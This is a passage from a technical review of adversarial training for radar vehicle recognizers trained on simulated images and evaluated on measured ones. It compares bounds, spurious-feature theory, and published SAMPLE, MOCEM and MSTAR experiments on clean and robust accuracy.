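The bound has the same weakness when measured images are mixed into the training data. Sehwag and colleagues proved that if a share p of the training distribution is real, the bound is multiplied by 1 − p, so 5% measured images would shrink it by only 5%. On SAMPLE, however, Inkawhich and colleagues found that the same share raised clean accuracy from about 50% to 85%. The contrast suggests that the pixel distance between two datasets is a poor guide to what a network can learn from them, although clean accuracy is not the same as average robustness.

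The distance would also be difficult to estimate. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a Wasserstein distance to bound a related quantity, the gap between adversarial loss on a training sample and on the distribution it was drawn from. When data have many dimensions, the Wasserstein distance between a sample and its distribution shrinks very slowly as the sample grows, so the 1,345 SAMPLE pairs, with thousands of pixels each, are far too few for a precise estimate.

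Finally, average robustness does not determine robust accuracy. With a perturbation budget of 1, robust accuracy is 100% if every image has a margin of 2. If half the images have a margin of 4 and the other half a margin of 0, the average margin is still 2, but robust accuracy is 50%.

### A bound on adversarial error

Wang and colleagues bounded the adversarial error itself, the quantity 1 − R_meas. They started from a 2010 theorem by Ben-David and colleagues about clean error when there are two classes:

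clean error on measured images ≤ clean error on simulated images + ½d + γ

Their version for adversarial error is

1 − R_meas ≤ e_sim + max over perturbed measured images of [d + 2γ] + a sampling term

- e_sim is the clean error on the simulated training images.
- d is the divergence between simulated and measured images. Take any two recognizers of the chosen type and compare how often they disagree on each kind of image. Twice the largest difference, over all such pairs of recognizers, is d, which runs from 0 to 2.
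- γ is the ideal joint loss. It is the lowest total error that any single recognizer of this type can achieve on the two kinds of image together. Computing it requires labels for the measured images.
- The sampling term accounts for the limited number of images and shrinks as that number grows. The inequality holds with high probability, not with certainty.

The maximum appears because an attacker who perturbs every measured image in effect creates a new target distribution. Adversarial error on the original images equals ordinary error on the worst distribution the attacker can create, so Wang and colleagues could apply the argument for clean error to that distribution. The attacker can also leave every image unchanged, so the maximum is at least as large as the value for unperturbed images, and the bound on adversarial error is never smaller than the bound on clean error. The ideal joint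 loss may also grow, since one recognizer must handle both simulated images and the worst versions of measured ones.

None of this shows that robust accuracy falls more than clean accuracy, because the true error can lie anywhere below an upper bound. If the bounds were 30% for clean error and 60% for adversarial error, the actual errors could still be 25% and 26%. Robust accuracy on simulated images, R_sim, does not appear in the inequality, so the inequality cannot give the size of a drop from R_sim to R_meas. Wang and colleagues derived a training method from the bound that improved robustness in their tests, but this does not show that the bound is tight, since a loose bound can also lead to a useful method.

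For neural networks, the ceiling is probably too high to be informative. The divergence d is large whenever a network of the chosen type can tell the two kinds of image apart. Sehwag and colleagues found that a four-layer network distinguished DDPM images from real photographs with 97.0% accuracy, even though DDPM was the best of the seven generators. For recognizers at least as flexible as that network, d would be about 1.88, so the ceiling would be at least 94% for clean error and over 100% for adversarial error. Radar simulators are unlikely to do better, because simulated and measured SAMPLE images tended to separate in the feature plot.

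*Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler inequality, in which adversarial error on the target images is at most the clean error plus the share of images on which the attack changes the prediction. A developer with unlabeled measured images might try to reduce that share by training the network to make the same prediction before and after an attack, but without labels this can also reinforce wrong predictions. When Huang and colleagues tried this training with five domain adaptation methods on four datasets, accuracy under attack rose only a little and clean accuracy dropped considerably.

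### Adversarial training can increase reliance on misleading features

The theory so far assumes a fixed recognizer, but adversarial training also changes which features a network uses, and some features carry over to measured images better than others. A spurious feature correlates with the class in the training data but is not part of what defines the class, like water behind a photographed duck.

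Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied a linear model that predicts a number Y from normally distributed features. Y depends only on the core features, but the spurious ones correlate with them. If the model has weights θ and an ordinary mean squared error of σ², its mean squared error under attack is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

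with c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. The term ε‖θ‖_q is the furthest an attacker can push the prediction. Its norm is the dual of the attacker's: an attacker limited in the p-norm faces the q-norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Adversarial training therefore accepts some extra ordinary error in exchange for weights with a smaller q-norm.

A small example shows when a spurious feature helps. Suppose one core feature predicts Y, and a spurious feature is an exact copy of it in the training data. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or ½ on each, and both choices give the same predictions when there is no attack.

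- If the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ₁ norm), the attacker's push depends on the largest weight. Sharing the weight cuts the push from ε to 0.5ε.
- If the budget limits the Euclidean norm (ℓ₂), sharing cuts the push from ε to 0.71ε.
- If the budget limits the maximum norm (ℓ∞), the push depends on the sum of the weights. It stays at ε, because the attacker can alter both features at no extra cost.

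Under the maximum norm (ℓ∞), a spurious feature helps only if it varies on a larger scale than the core one. Suppose the spurious feature is a copy of the core feature, three times as large. A weight of ⅓ on the copy alone then gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and an attack can shift the output only a third as far. In calculations by Moayeri and colleagues with two core and three spurious features, larger attack budgets moved more of the weight onto spurious features under ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks, but under ℓ∞ attacks this happened only after they scaled those features up. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the theory assumes core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, and that it describes the goal of adversarial training, not what happens with a finite sample.

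They then tested 20 adversarially trained photo classifiers, half trained with ℓ₂ attacks and half with ℓ∞ attacks. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the training images show water birds on water or land birds on land. When the background did not match the bird, all ten ℓ₂ networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than an ordinary network. On another dataset, one ℓ₂ network lost 18.9% of its accuracy when backgrounds were replaced with ones from random classes, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart. The extra loss appeared only where the change of data broke the link between background and class. Blur and noise, which leave that link intact, did not hurt the adversarially trained networks disproportionately.

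Those tests measured clean accuracy, but Moayeri and colleagues also measured robust accuracy, which is accuracy under attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images so that the tint usually indicated which half of the classes an image belonged to, and they kept the tint in the test images. The tint raised robust accuracy by up to four times as much as it raised clean accuracy. A recognizer that gains robustness from a misleading cue in simulation could therefore lose more robust accuracy than clean accuracy once the cue disappears. This is an inference, because the experiment did not remove the cue at test time.

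### What this could mean for a simulated vehicle

The MOCEM training set contains good candidates for such cues, including the BTR60's false corners and the ZSU23-4's metal log. Each error recurs across the training images of a single class, so a network could use it to identify the vehicle.

Radar attacks often use the maximum norm, which limits how much each pixel can change, so the strength of the false echo matters. If an echo of amplitude 0.1 lies on ground of amplitude 0.01, it is 0.32 brighter than the ground after the logarithmic compression that Kim and colleagues use. That is more than ten times a budget of ε = 0.03, so an attacker could barely dim the echo. Adversarial training could therefore make a model rely on the false echo more than ordinary training does, and the echo would be missing from measured images.

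Measured radar images provide an example, although without adversarial training, of how much accuracy a classifier can lose when a cue stops predicting the class. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traces a link between vehicle type and background in MSTAR to the texture of the clutter and its strength relative to the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicles and still got 73.3% accuracy on MSTAR's ten classes and 63.3% on the 40 classes of ATRNet-STAR.

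Shaya then trained networks on two simple ATRNet-STAR scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones. Accuracy was 22.8% with the whole image and 30.8% with only the vehicle visible, so the background now reduced accuracy. A simulator that gives every vehicle the same kind of ground avoids this cue, but not false echoes on the vehicle itself.

### The argument that robust features carry over

A good argument also supports the opposite prediction. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) starts from the idea that a network can transfer only features that two domains share. Ordinary networks often rely on faint patterns that look meaningless to people, while adversarially trained ones rely more on features that people also recognize. In radar, an attacker can erase or imitate any simulator artifact fainter than ε, such as a slight regularity in the computed noise, so adversarial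 training should teach the network to ignore such artifacts. The network could still use strong echoes from plates and corners, many of which appear in both simulated and measured images.

Experiments with photographs partly support this. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that robust networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on the original task but often did better after further training on a new one. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) reports that robustness itself can carry over to a new task without adversarial training on that task. The feature-extracting layers of a robust network seemed to filter out irrelevant parts of the image. Starting from an ordinary network could still give higher clean accuracy, although additional techniques closed that gap.

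These experiments retrained part or all of the network on labeled images from the new task. A recognizer trained purely in simulation gets no such correction, so if it had learned to rely on a false echo, it would continue to do so. *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (2022) also questions whether robustness is the cause. It measures performance on the new data relative to the old, much as the relative drop does, and finds that more robust networks sometimes transferred worse. It explains this by regularization, meaning training constraints that keep a network's features simple. Stronger regularization improved relative performance on the new data, and a developer can apply it without using any attacks.

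Both arguments can hold for the same simulated image. Adversarial training may make a network rely less on faint artifacts and more on strong ones, and the net effect would depend on which kind the simulator produces. A larger perturbation budget would not solve the problem, because it would make the network ignore weaker genuine echoes as well as stronger artifacts, and nothing in the simulated images distinguishes a false corner from a real one.

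## Radar experiments: adversarial training on simulated images, accuracy on measured ones

Radar researchers have mostly used adversarial training on simulated images to improve clean accuracy on measured ones, rather than to resist attacks. Theory doesn't clearly predict whether this will work, because the training could make a network ignore faint simulator artifacts or rely more on strong ones. Experiments on two sets of simulated images indicate which effect on clean accuracy is larger.

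### Early tests on SAMPLE

In *Adversarial training on SAR images*, one of the earlier attempts, Lewis, Cai and Bullard (2020) trained a classifier on simulated SAMPLE images and adversarial examples computed from them. Such training can improve accuracy on new images from the same source. They hoped it would also widen the range of images that the network assigns to the right vehicle, so that it included more of the measured ones. The benefit was marginal. They did not attack the measured test images, so the experiment tested only clean accuracy.

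Inkawhich and colleagues benefited much more from the same idea in 2021. They trained three networks, including ResNet18 and a wider version of it, on simulated SAMPLE images alone. Their adversarial training used PGD with 50 steps and maximum-norm budgets of 2, 4 and 8 on the 255-level brightness scale. They trained each network 100 times per setting, a sensible precaution with only 806 training images. When Kim and colleagues later trained a plain ResNet18 ten times on the same simulated images, its accuracy on measured images had a standard deviation of about 6 points.

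Adversarial training alone raised average accuracy on measured images by 21.5 points, about as much as adding random Gaussian noise to the training images. The gain varied by network, with ResNet18 improving by only 13 points, from 63.84% to 76.78%. The best combination of methods averaged 91.87%. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, passed 95%.

Adversarial training was not essential to those high scores. ResNet18 reached 88.28% with noise and dropout together. Adding adversarial training raised this to 89.50%, while adding label smoothing instead raised it to 91.09%.

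Inkawhich and colleagues did not attack the measured images either. Training with Gaussian noise gave nearly the same accuracy on clean measured images as training with PGD. But noise gave little protection against attacks in the digit experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues, so radar recognizers trained by these two methods could differ greatly under attack even if their clean accuracy were the same.

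### What the saliency maps can show

A saliency map marks the pixels that most influence a network's answer. One common method computes how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Inkawhich and colleagues found that the marked pixels lay largely in the background for a network with standard training, but moved onto the vehicle with their improved methods. This makes the higher accuracy more believable, because a network that relies on the background is unlikely to classify measured images correctly if the simulated ground is inaccurate.

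The shift is not specific to adversarial training, since Kim and colleagues saw a similar one in their SHAP analysis after training with Gaussian noise alone. A marked pixel on the vehicle also does not necessarily belong to a genuine feature, because a network that relied on a false corner in the 3D model would produce marks there too.

The maps are even weaker evidence of robustness, because software often rescales each one for display. Two networks can therefore have identical-looking maps even if one is ten times as sensitive to every pixel. Other things equal, an attacker could fool the more sensitive network with a perturbation only a tenth as large.

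### Why both methods help on SAMPLE

ResNet18 has about 11 million adjustable weights, so it can fit 806 simulated images in a great many ways, and most of those ways will depend on details that measured images lack. Regularization narrows the choice. For a small budget under the maximum norm, the loss that adversarial training minimizes is approximately

L(x) + ε‖∇L‖₁

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. The second term is large when many slight pixel changes could together raise the loss. Training therefore favors networks that depend on a few strong features over networks that depend on many faint ones. If the faint ones are simulator artifacts, accuracy on measured images rises, and no attacker is needed for that benefit.

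Training with random noise also penalizes sensitivity to small changes, but less efficiently. Consider a linear model with weights of equal size m on all 16,384 pixels of a 128 × 128 image with brightness from 0 to 1. An attack with ε = 2/255, the smallest of the three budgets, moves the model's score by about 128m. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, the strength that Kim and colleagues copied from the 2021 work, typically moves it by about 51m, even though it changes each pixel about 50 times as much. Real networks are not linear, so this is only a rough guide. Still, if insensitivity to small changes were all that mattered, one would expect adversarial training to have had a clear lead over training with noise.

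Noise probably had another advantage on SAMPLE. The ground in the simulated images has too little speckle, and Kim and colleagues argue that a network trained on them can learn the ground as well as the vehicle. Added noise changes the ground's texture each time the network trains on an image, so the texture stops being useful. The noise also covers the vehicle, but the vehicle's strongest echoes remain visible.

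Their own method, soft segmented randomization, supports this explanation. It fits three bell curves to the brightness values of each simulated image. Two mostly describe ground and shadow, and the third mostly describes the vehicle's echoes. The method then randomly changes the mean and spread of only the ground and shadow curves. Without adversarial training, it raised ResNet18's accuracy on measured SAMPLE images from 52.45% to 90.22%, and to 94.69% with added noise. Much of the gap on SAMPLE therefore seems to come from the brightness and graininess of the background, which a developer can randomize directly.

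With noise alone, the same network reached only 61.84% accuracy, far below the 88.28% that Inkawhich and colleagues obtained with noise and dropout. Dropout may explain part of the difference, and so may the way each team compressed the radar's brightness range. Results in Kreucher's *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks* suggest that the compression could matter. Kreucher trained more than thirty networks on simulated SAMPLE images with six kinds of preprocessing, without adversarial training, and tested them on the measured images. The preprocessing that generally worked best kept only the 400 brightest pixels of each image and rounded them to six levels, which removed nearly all of the ground. Simply scaling the brightness, as is usual for photographs, did worse because a few very bright pixels dominated what the network learned.

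### Simulated vehicles that do not match the real ones

Unlike SAMPLE's 3D models, the MOCEM models do not closely match the measured vehicles, so Camus and colleagues (2022) repeated Inkawhich and colleagues' methods on MOCEM images. They trained a ResNet18 network 50 times for each method and tested it on the measured MSTAR images. They also ran the methods on their modified SAMPLE test, which has unaligned images and additional vehicle variants. The table gives average clean accuracy, with Inkawhich and colleagues' results in the first column of figures.

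| Training method | Original SAMPLE test | Modified SAMPLE test, random shifts | MOCEM to MSTAR, no shifts | MOCEM to MSTAR, random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.84% | 38.53% | 23.52% | 43.06% |
| Adversarial training | 76.78% | 47.81% | 27.20% | 54.48% |
| Noise and dropout | 88.28% | 56.26% | 21.00% | 30.01% |
| All three | 89.50% | 66.06% | 21.87% | 36.94% |

With MOCEM images without shifts, adversarial training was the most accurate method tried, but it reached only 27% on measured images. Every method converged well on the simulated images, so a developer without measured ones would have had no warning, and tuning the settings on simulated data would not have helped.

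Random shifts of up to five pixels doubled accuracy on measured images to 54%. Adversarial training cannot replace these shifts, because moving a bright echo by even one pixel exceeds the perturbation budget many times over. No allowed perturbation therefore resembles a vehicle slightly off center.

Adversarial training helped more on the modified SAMPLE test, where the best accuracy fell from 91% to 66%. With random shifts, adding it to noise and dropout raised accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 1 point on the original test. It may seem unnecessary on SAMPLE mainly because the original test leaves few errors for it to correct.

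### Adversarial training with domain randomization

Domain randomization means varying a simulator's settings so widely in training that reality falls somewhere within the range. Roboticists developed it for machines that learn in simulated surroundings. Camus and colleagues adapted it to radar and combined it with adversarial training in a method they later called ADASCA. Each time the network goes through the training set, the software draws new values for every image:

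- the resolution, from about 0.2 to 0.35 meters in each direction
- the strength of the ground clutter, over a range of 15 decibels (a factor of about 30 in power), and its statistical distribution
- the radar's thermal noise, over a range of 10 decibels
- the vehicle's position, up to five pixels off center in each direction

It also deletes a random half of the vehicle's brightest points so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. The clutter and position ranges are wide because a developer would not know these values in advance.

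For the adversarial part, Camus and colleagues replaced the 50-step PGD with one-step FGSM and the maximum norm with the Euclidean norm. With g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the perturbation under this norm is

δ = εg / ‖g‖₂

with ε = 2. Pixels with a large gradient change most, whereas ordinary FGSM moves every pixel equally. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the image has 128 × 128 pixels, this budget allows a root-mean-square change of 2/128, or about 4/255, which is comparable to the middle budget of the 2021 experiments.

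One-step (FGSM) training gave higher accuracy than PGD training and needed far less computing. It is a reasonable choice for clean accuracy, but it does not always protect against PGD attacks, so these networks may not be robust even on simulated images.

The full method averaged 75.34% accuracy on MSTAR. It combined the predictions of ten networks of a larger type, DenseNet121, by averaging them, with each network applied to 20 shifted copies of the test image. Camus and colleagues removed the method's components one after another to find out what each contributed.

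| What remained | Accuracy on MSTAR |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.34% |
| Without the shifted copies of each test image | 74.24% |
| Also with one network instead of ten | 73.36% |
| Also with ResNet18 instead of DenseNet121 | 66.70% |
| Also without adversarial training | 50.48% |
| Also without domain randomization | 43.06% |
| Also without random shifts | 23.52% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on measured images by 16.22 points. The gain from domain randomization depends on the single clutter level a developer would otherwise have to pick. Randomization added 7.42 points over the level used in the table, which was a good guess close to the average in the MSTAR images, and 24.95 points over the worst level tried.

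Adversarial training and domain randomization seem to complement each other. For a ResNet18 trained on MOCEM images, adversarial training added 4 points of accuracy without randomization, 11 with random shifts, and 16 with full domain randomization. Some of the last increase may come from switching to FGSM and the Euclidean norm. The pattern still makes sense if randomization handles large differences between simulated and measured images, such as position and clutter, while adversarial training handles faint ones.

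This is also the best available evidence on whether adversarial training harms a network by making it depend on false echoes, as the theory of spurious features suggests it might. The MOCEM images contain several false echoes, yet clean accuracy rose, so any harm was smaller than the benefit. Accuracy could still have fallen for particular vehicles. The full method recognized only 59% of the BTR60s, whose 3D model has false corners, but it did even worse on the BRDM2 (48%) and did well on the D7 bulldozer (82%), despite the misplaced blade in its model. Camus and colleagues give these figures only for the full method, so adversarial training could have lowered accuracy on the BTR60 while raising it overall.

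The number of simulated images matters as well. In a smaller test with the five vehicles that MSTAR and SAMPLE share, the method reached 64.08% accuracy with 386 MOCEM images and 78.82% with 2,215. The best of the older methods, trained on SAMPLE's 386 simulated images, reached 55.48%, although SAMPLE's 3D models matched most of the test vehicles.

For two vehicles, networks trained on simulated MOCEM images were more accurate than networks trained on measured images of a different vehicle of the same type. They averaged 80.16% on the BMP2 and 77.22% on the T72, compared with about 68% and 72%. The comparison is biased toward simulation because the networks trained on measured images used an older design without any of the new techniques.

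All of these are clean accuracies, because Camus and colleagues did not attack the MSTAR images. The 16-point difference therefore supports using adversarial training as regularization, but robust accuracy on measured images remains unknown.

### Why Gaussian noise failed on MOCEM images

With MOCEM training images and random shifts, adversarial training raised accuracy by 11 points, while noise and dropout lowered it by 13. The image background probably explains part of the difference. Camus and colleagues gave the MOCEM images the thermal noise of the MSTAR radar and, in this test, a clutter level close to the MSTAR average, so there was less missing graininess for the added noise to supply.

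Differences in the vehicles themselves were a bigger problem. Noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel does not resemble a missing fuel barrel or a turned turret, and strong noise can hide the weaker echoes that distinguish similar vehicles. Adversarial perturbations are much fainter, so they leave those echoes visible, and training on them still makes the network less likely to depend on very small details.

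The type of noise matters too. Domain randomization also varies noise and clutter, but it does so with radar statistics and before the software forms the final image. It improved accuracy on the MOCEM images even compared with a well-chosen fixed clutter level. Kreucher points out that Rayleigh or Weibull distributions, which are skewed and never negative, describe radar noise and clutter better than a Gaussian does.

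This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Camus and colleagues did not test noise without dropout, so dropout may be partly responsible. Noise can also fail with SAMPLE's own simulated images. In the five-vehicle test, adding noise and dropout to random shifts lowered accuracy from 49.59% to 42.38%, although the same addition had raised accuracy by 18 points in the ten-vehicle version of the modified test. When Kim and colleagues pasted measured SAMPLE vehicles onto other MSTAR terrain, noise lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 79.68% to 75.99% but helped most of the other networks.

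### Detecting vehicles in real terrain

Software has to find a vehicle in a much larger image before identifying it. In *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024) trained two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, for this task. They inserted MOCEM vehicles and their shadows into measured MSTAR images of empty terrain, randomized the radar settings as before, and used FGSM for adversarial training. They kept 20 of the terrain images for testing.

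The table gives average precision, which summarizes how well a detector finds the vehicles without raising false alarms. A detection counts as correct here if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least 25% of their combined area.

| Test images | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicles in measured terrain | 83.4% | 88.1% |
| Measured vehicles in measured terrain | 89.3% | 91.4% |
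| Patchworks of complete measured images | 98.3% | 85.1% |

Both detectors did better on inserted measured vehicles than on inserted simulated ones, so there was no sign of a simulation-to-measurement gap. However, the overlap threshold was lenient. At the more usual 50%, Faster R-CNN scored only 49.2% on measured vehicles in measured terrain, and RetinaNet scored 83.2%. Camus and colleagues argue that the stricter threshold is unreasonable for such small objects, because an error of a few pixels in the box is enough to bring the overlap below 50%.

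A detector could also respond to traces of the insertion instead of the vehicles themselves. The patchworks rule this out as the main explanation, since their vehicles still stand on their original ground. Camus and colleagues also inserted simulated trees and houses, which the detectors mostly did not flag.

These results cannot be credited to adversarial training. The terrain in the training images was real, which removes much of the difference between simulated and measured images that hurts recognizers, and telling a vehicle from a field is easier than telling a T72 from a T62. Camus and colleagues did not train a version without adversarial training for comparison, and they did not attack the test images.

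### Letting the adversary choose the scene

An adversary in training can change physical conditions instead of individual pixels. Clark and Zelnio (2023), in *Synthetic aperture radar physics-based image randomization for identification training*, varied simulated vehicles and backgrounds in physically realistic ways, much as Camus and colleagues did. Clark, Walters and Zelnio (2024), in *Adversarial physics-based augmentations for robust training using synthetic data*, then used an adversarial strategy, rather than chance, to explore variations of background and sensor during training.

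In the formula of Mądry and colleagues, the inner maximum would then run over scene and sensor settings instead of pixel changes:

min over θ of E[ max over s of L(f(T(x, s)), y) ]

Here s stands for the settings, such as clutter strength and sensor noise, and T(x, s) is the resulting image. Searching for the settings that confuse the network most is more efficient than drawing settings at random, because five settings with ten levels each give 100,000 combinations and random draws will rarely hit the worst few. The changes can also be far larger than any pixel budget would allow, which brings them closer to the real differences between simulated and measured images.

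However, such training gives no particular reason to expect resistance to pixel attacks. A network can learn to handle every plausible type of ground and still fail when an attacker adds a faint pattern that no ground would produce. Clark and colleagues used the adversary to select training variations and kept the measured images as an ordinary test set, so their work also concerns clean accuracy.

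### Results from 2025 and 2026

Clean accuracy on MSTAR has continued to rise for networks trained entirely on simulated images. Camus and colleagues (2025) reached 80.58% with MOCEM images, mainly by simulating at a finer pixel spacing and then reducing the images, so that echoes no longer had to sit at the center of a pixel. Training on images from the Salsa simulator raised accuracy to 86.35%, and training on images from both simulators raised it to 87.91%. Many of the remaining errors were between similar tanks, with the networks classifying a fifth of the T72s as T62s. Delhommé and colleagues (2025) reached almost 71% with a different augmentation method, which varies the individual echoes of MOCEM vehicles.

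In their earlier work, Camus and colleagues preferred FGSM and the Euclidean norm because they gave better accuracy. If they judged this on the MSTAR test images, the reported accuracy would be somewhat optimistic. The 2025 work also includes a blind trial that avoids this problem. It used different vehicles and a different radar, and the team that simulated the images and trained the networks never saw the measured images. The results were similar to the earlier ones.

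Neither this work nor its 2026 successor repeats the 2022 test of removing adversarial training. In that test, adversarial training contributed 16 points, but the simulated images were less accurate then, so its contribution may have shrunk since. On SAMPLE, where the simulation is closest to the measurements, adversarial training added only about a point to the accuracy reached with noise and dropout.

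Camus and colleagues (2026) report 93.59% accuracy on simulated test images under attack and 87% on unperturbed measured images, so the attack was a milder test than the switch to real data. They do not state the attack's budget, so the 93.59% cannot be used to measure robustness even within the simulation.

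## Radar experiments under attack

No published study appears to have adversarially trained a radar recognizer on simulated images alone and then attacked it on measured ones. But researchers have attacked recognizers trained and tested on images from the same source, and have used simulated images to attack recognizers trained on measured ones. These experiments give a reasonable starting value for robust accuracy and some evidence that simulated and measured data expose the same weaknesses.

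### Robustness when training and test data match

In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained three networks on measured images and attacked them on other measured images. They mainly wanted to shrink robust recognizers enough to run on small satellites, but they also report accuracies for the full-sized networks. They limited perturbations to 8/255 under the maximum norm and used 10 PGD steps in training and 20 in testing. Besides MSTAR, they used FUSAR-Ship, a set of ship images from which they took only 500 for training.

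| Network | MSTAR clean | MSTAR robust | Ratio R/C | Ships clean | Ships robust | Ratio R/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.57% | 75.71% | 0.78 | 54.52% | 42.36% | 0.78 |
| AlexNet | 92.29% | 75.42% | 0.82 | 44.96% | 39.04% | 0.87 |
| Two-Stream | 94.76% | 83.79% | 0.88 | 52.05% | 41.81% | 0.80 |

On MSTAR, the attack lowered the networks' accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. Attn-CNN had the highest clean accuracy but was no more robust than AlexNet, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness even without a change of data. Accuracies on the ship data are far lower, but the ratios of robust to clean accuracy are similar. A hard task therefore doesn't necessarily reduce robust accuracy by a larger share than clean accuracy. However, the ship classes are very unequal in size, and a network that simply favors the largest class is hard to fool.

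The MSTAR figures are probably somewhat high, because the training and test images show the same vehicles against the same backgrounds. PGD was also the only attack used, and AutoAttack, which combines several different attacks, might have caused more errors. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), an adversarially trained photo classifier scored 51.69% under 20-step PGD, 51.46% under 50-step PGD and 48.19% under AutoAttack.

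Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced techniques for robust SAR ATR*, tested adversarial training separately on measured and simulated data. According to *Adversarial ML Radar Literature*, a set of slides by team member Majumder (2024), they perturbed the finished images in MSTAR, the measured dataset. In CV Domes, the simulated dataset, they perturbed the radar signal before forming the images. Adversarial training improved performance by up to 10% under extended operating conditions, which are tests that differ from the training data in ways such as viewing angle or vehicle variant. It also recovered as much as 40% in accuracy when the signal contained phase noise, which blurs the image. More complex networks benefited more.

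Those gains are for unfamiliar conditions and signal errors that no attacker chose, so they do not measure robust accuracy. The two datasets also contain different vehicles, so the team could not have trained a recognizer on the simulated set and tested it on the measured one.

Goodwin, Brown and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used only simulated data in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (2018). They computed 1,000 radar images of each of 715 objects and trained a network to distinguish cylinders, cones, domed cylinders and hourglass shapes. For adversarial training, they perturbed the radar signal with FGSM (ε = 0.001) before forming the image. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 87.1%.

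Goodwin and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation that fooled the network, as a percentage of the image's size, rather than robust accuracy. Adversarial training raised the average from 2.01% to 2.13%. The uncertainty on each figure was 0.11 percentage points, so the improvement may be due to chance. The gain may also be small because the network was trained to withstand changes to the signal but tested on changes to the pixels.

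Only Camus and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy under attack responds to a change in the radar data, and they used only simulated data. Recognizers trained with one type of ground under the vehicles averaged 93.02% accuracy on attacked images with the same type of ground, and about 3.7 points less on attacked images with other types. Training on all nine types of ground removed that loss. Without the accuracy on the same images before the attack, one can't tell whether the change of ground reduced robust accuracy more than clean accuracy.

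### Attacks computed from simulated images

Peng and colleagues reversed the roles of simulated and measured data, asking whether an attacker who has only simulated images can fool a recognizer trained on measured ones. This is a realistic threat to a military system because an army knows its own vehicles well enough to simulate them but is unlikely to obtain an opponent's recognizer. They tested eleven recognizers on SAMPLE with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

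| Data available to the attacker | Average success, basic PGD | Average success, best of six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Measured images | 51.87% | 79.53% |
| Simulated images only | 24.97% | 42.50% |

Having only simulated images roughly halved the attacker's success. Random noise fooled the recognizers on less than 0.2% of images, so the perturbations computed from simulated images did exploit real weaknesses. Peng and colleagues' own method raised the average from 42.5% to as much as 59%, and *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems' Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (2025) reports a further improvement in this kind of attack. Keeping measured data secret therefore gives a defender only partial protection.

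The averages combine very different results for different network designs. Basic PGD attacks computed from simulated images succeeded on 19.93% of measured images when both the attacker and the defender used ResNet18, and on 81.56% when both used ConvNeXt, a newer design. Evidently, two networks of the same design, one trained on simulated images and the other on measured ones, can share most of their weaknesses or relatively few.

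A rise in clean accuracy on measured images of vehicles does not necessarily make attacks on simulated images a better substitute for attacks on measured ones. Adding Gaussian noise to the simulated training images raised the clean accuracy of the attacker's ResNet18 on measured images from 66.47% to 90.91%, but the success rate of attacks made with it fell from 24.97% to 17.56%. A change to the network had the opposite effect, raising attack success to 45.22% and lowering clean accuracy to 46.82%.

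### What partial transfer means for adversarial training

Perturbations computed from simulated images sometimes work on measured ones. This suggests that adversarial training in simulation addresses some of the weaknesses that matter on measured images but not others.

The success rates do not show how large the covered share is. None of the eleven recognizers was adversarially trained, so the experiment did not test a defense. An adversarially trained recognizer would probably resist many of these perturbations, since they are designed to fool ordinary networks, but we cannot infer its robust accuracy from Peng and colleagues' results.

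The ResNet18 recognizer's robust accuracy was close to zero, because an attacker with full access to it fooled it on 99.63% of the measured images within the same budget. Subtracting 42.5% from 100% would therefore greatly overstate its robust accuracy.

Peng and colleagues attacked the same images that the recognizers had trained on. Networks tend to have larger margins on their training images, so attacks on new images might succeed more often. But the attacks also benefited from having a simulated counterpart of every measured image, with the same vehicle at the same angle. Attacks succeeded less often when the attacker's and defender's networks trained on different random subsets of the data, and a real attacker would face a larger mismatch.

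### What a pixel budget means in a radar image

The physical change that a pixel budget allows depends on how the software compresses the radar's brightness range. Without compression, brightness is proportional to amplitude. At the usual 8 bits per pixel, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can then raise a patch of ground from level 3 to level 11, nearly quadrupling its amplitude, but can change a vehicle echo at level 200 by only 4%. Goodwin and colleagues used a decibel scale, on which the same budget would allow a change of about 1.6 decibels, or 20% in amplitude, at every pixel, so an attacker could alter the ground much less.

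Scaling each image by its brightest pixel can make the same ε allow different relative changes even between the simulated and measured images of a SAMPLE pair. If the brightest pixel comes from a corner that is perfect in the 3D model but dented on the real vehicle, and the perfect corner reflects twice as strongly, every other echo is half as bright in the simulated image as in the measured one. The attacker can then change those echoes by twice as large a fraction.

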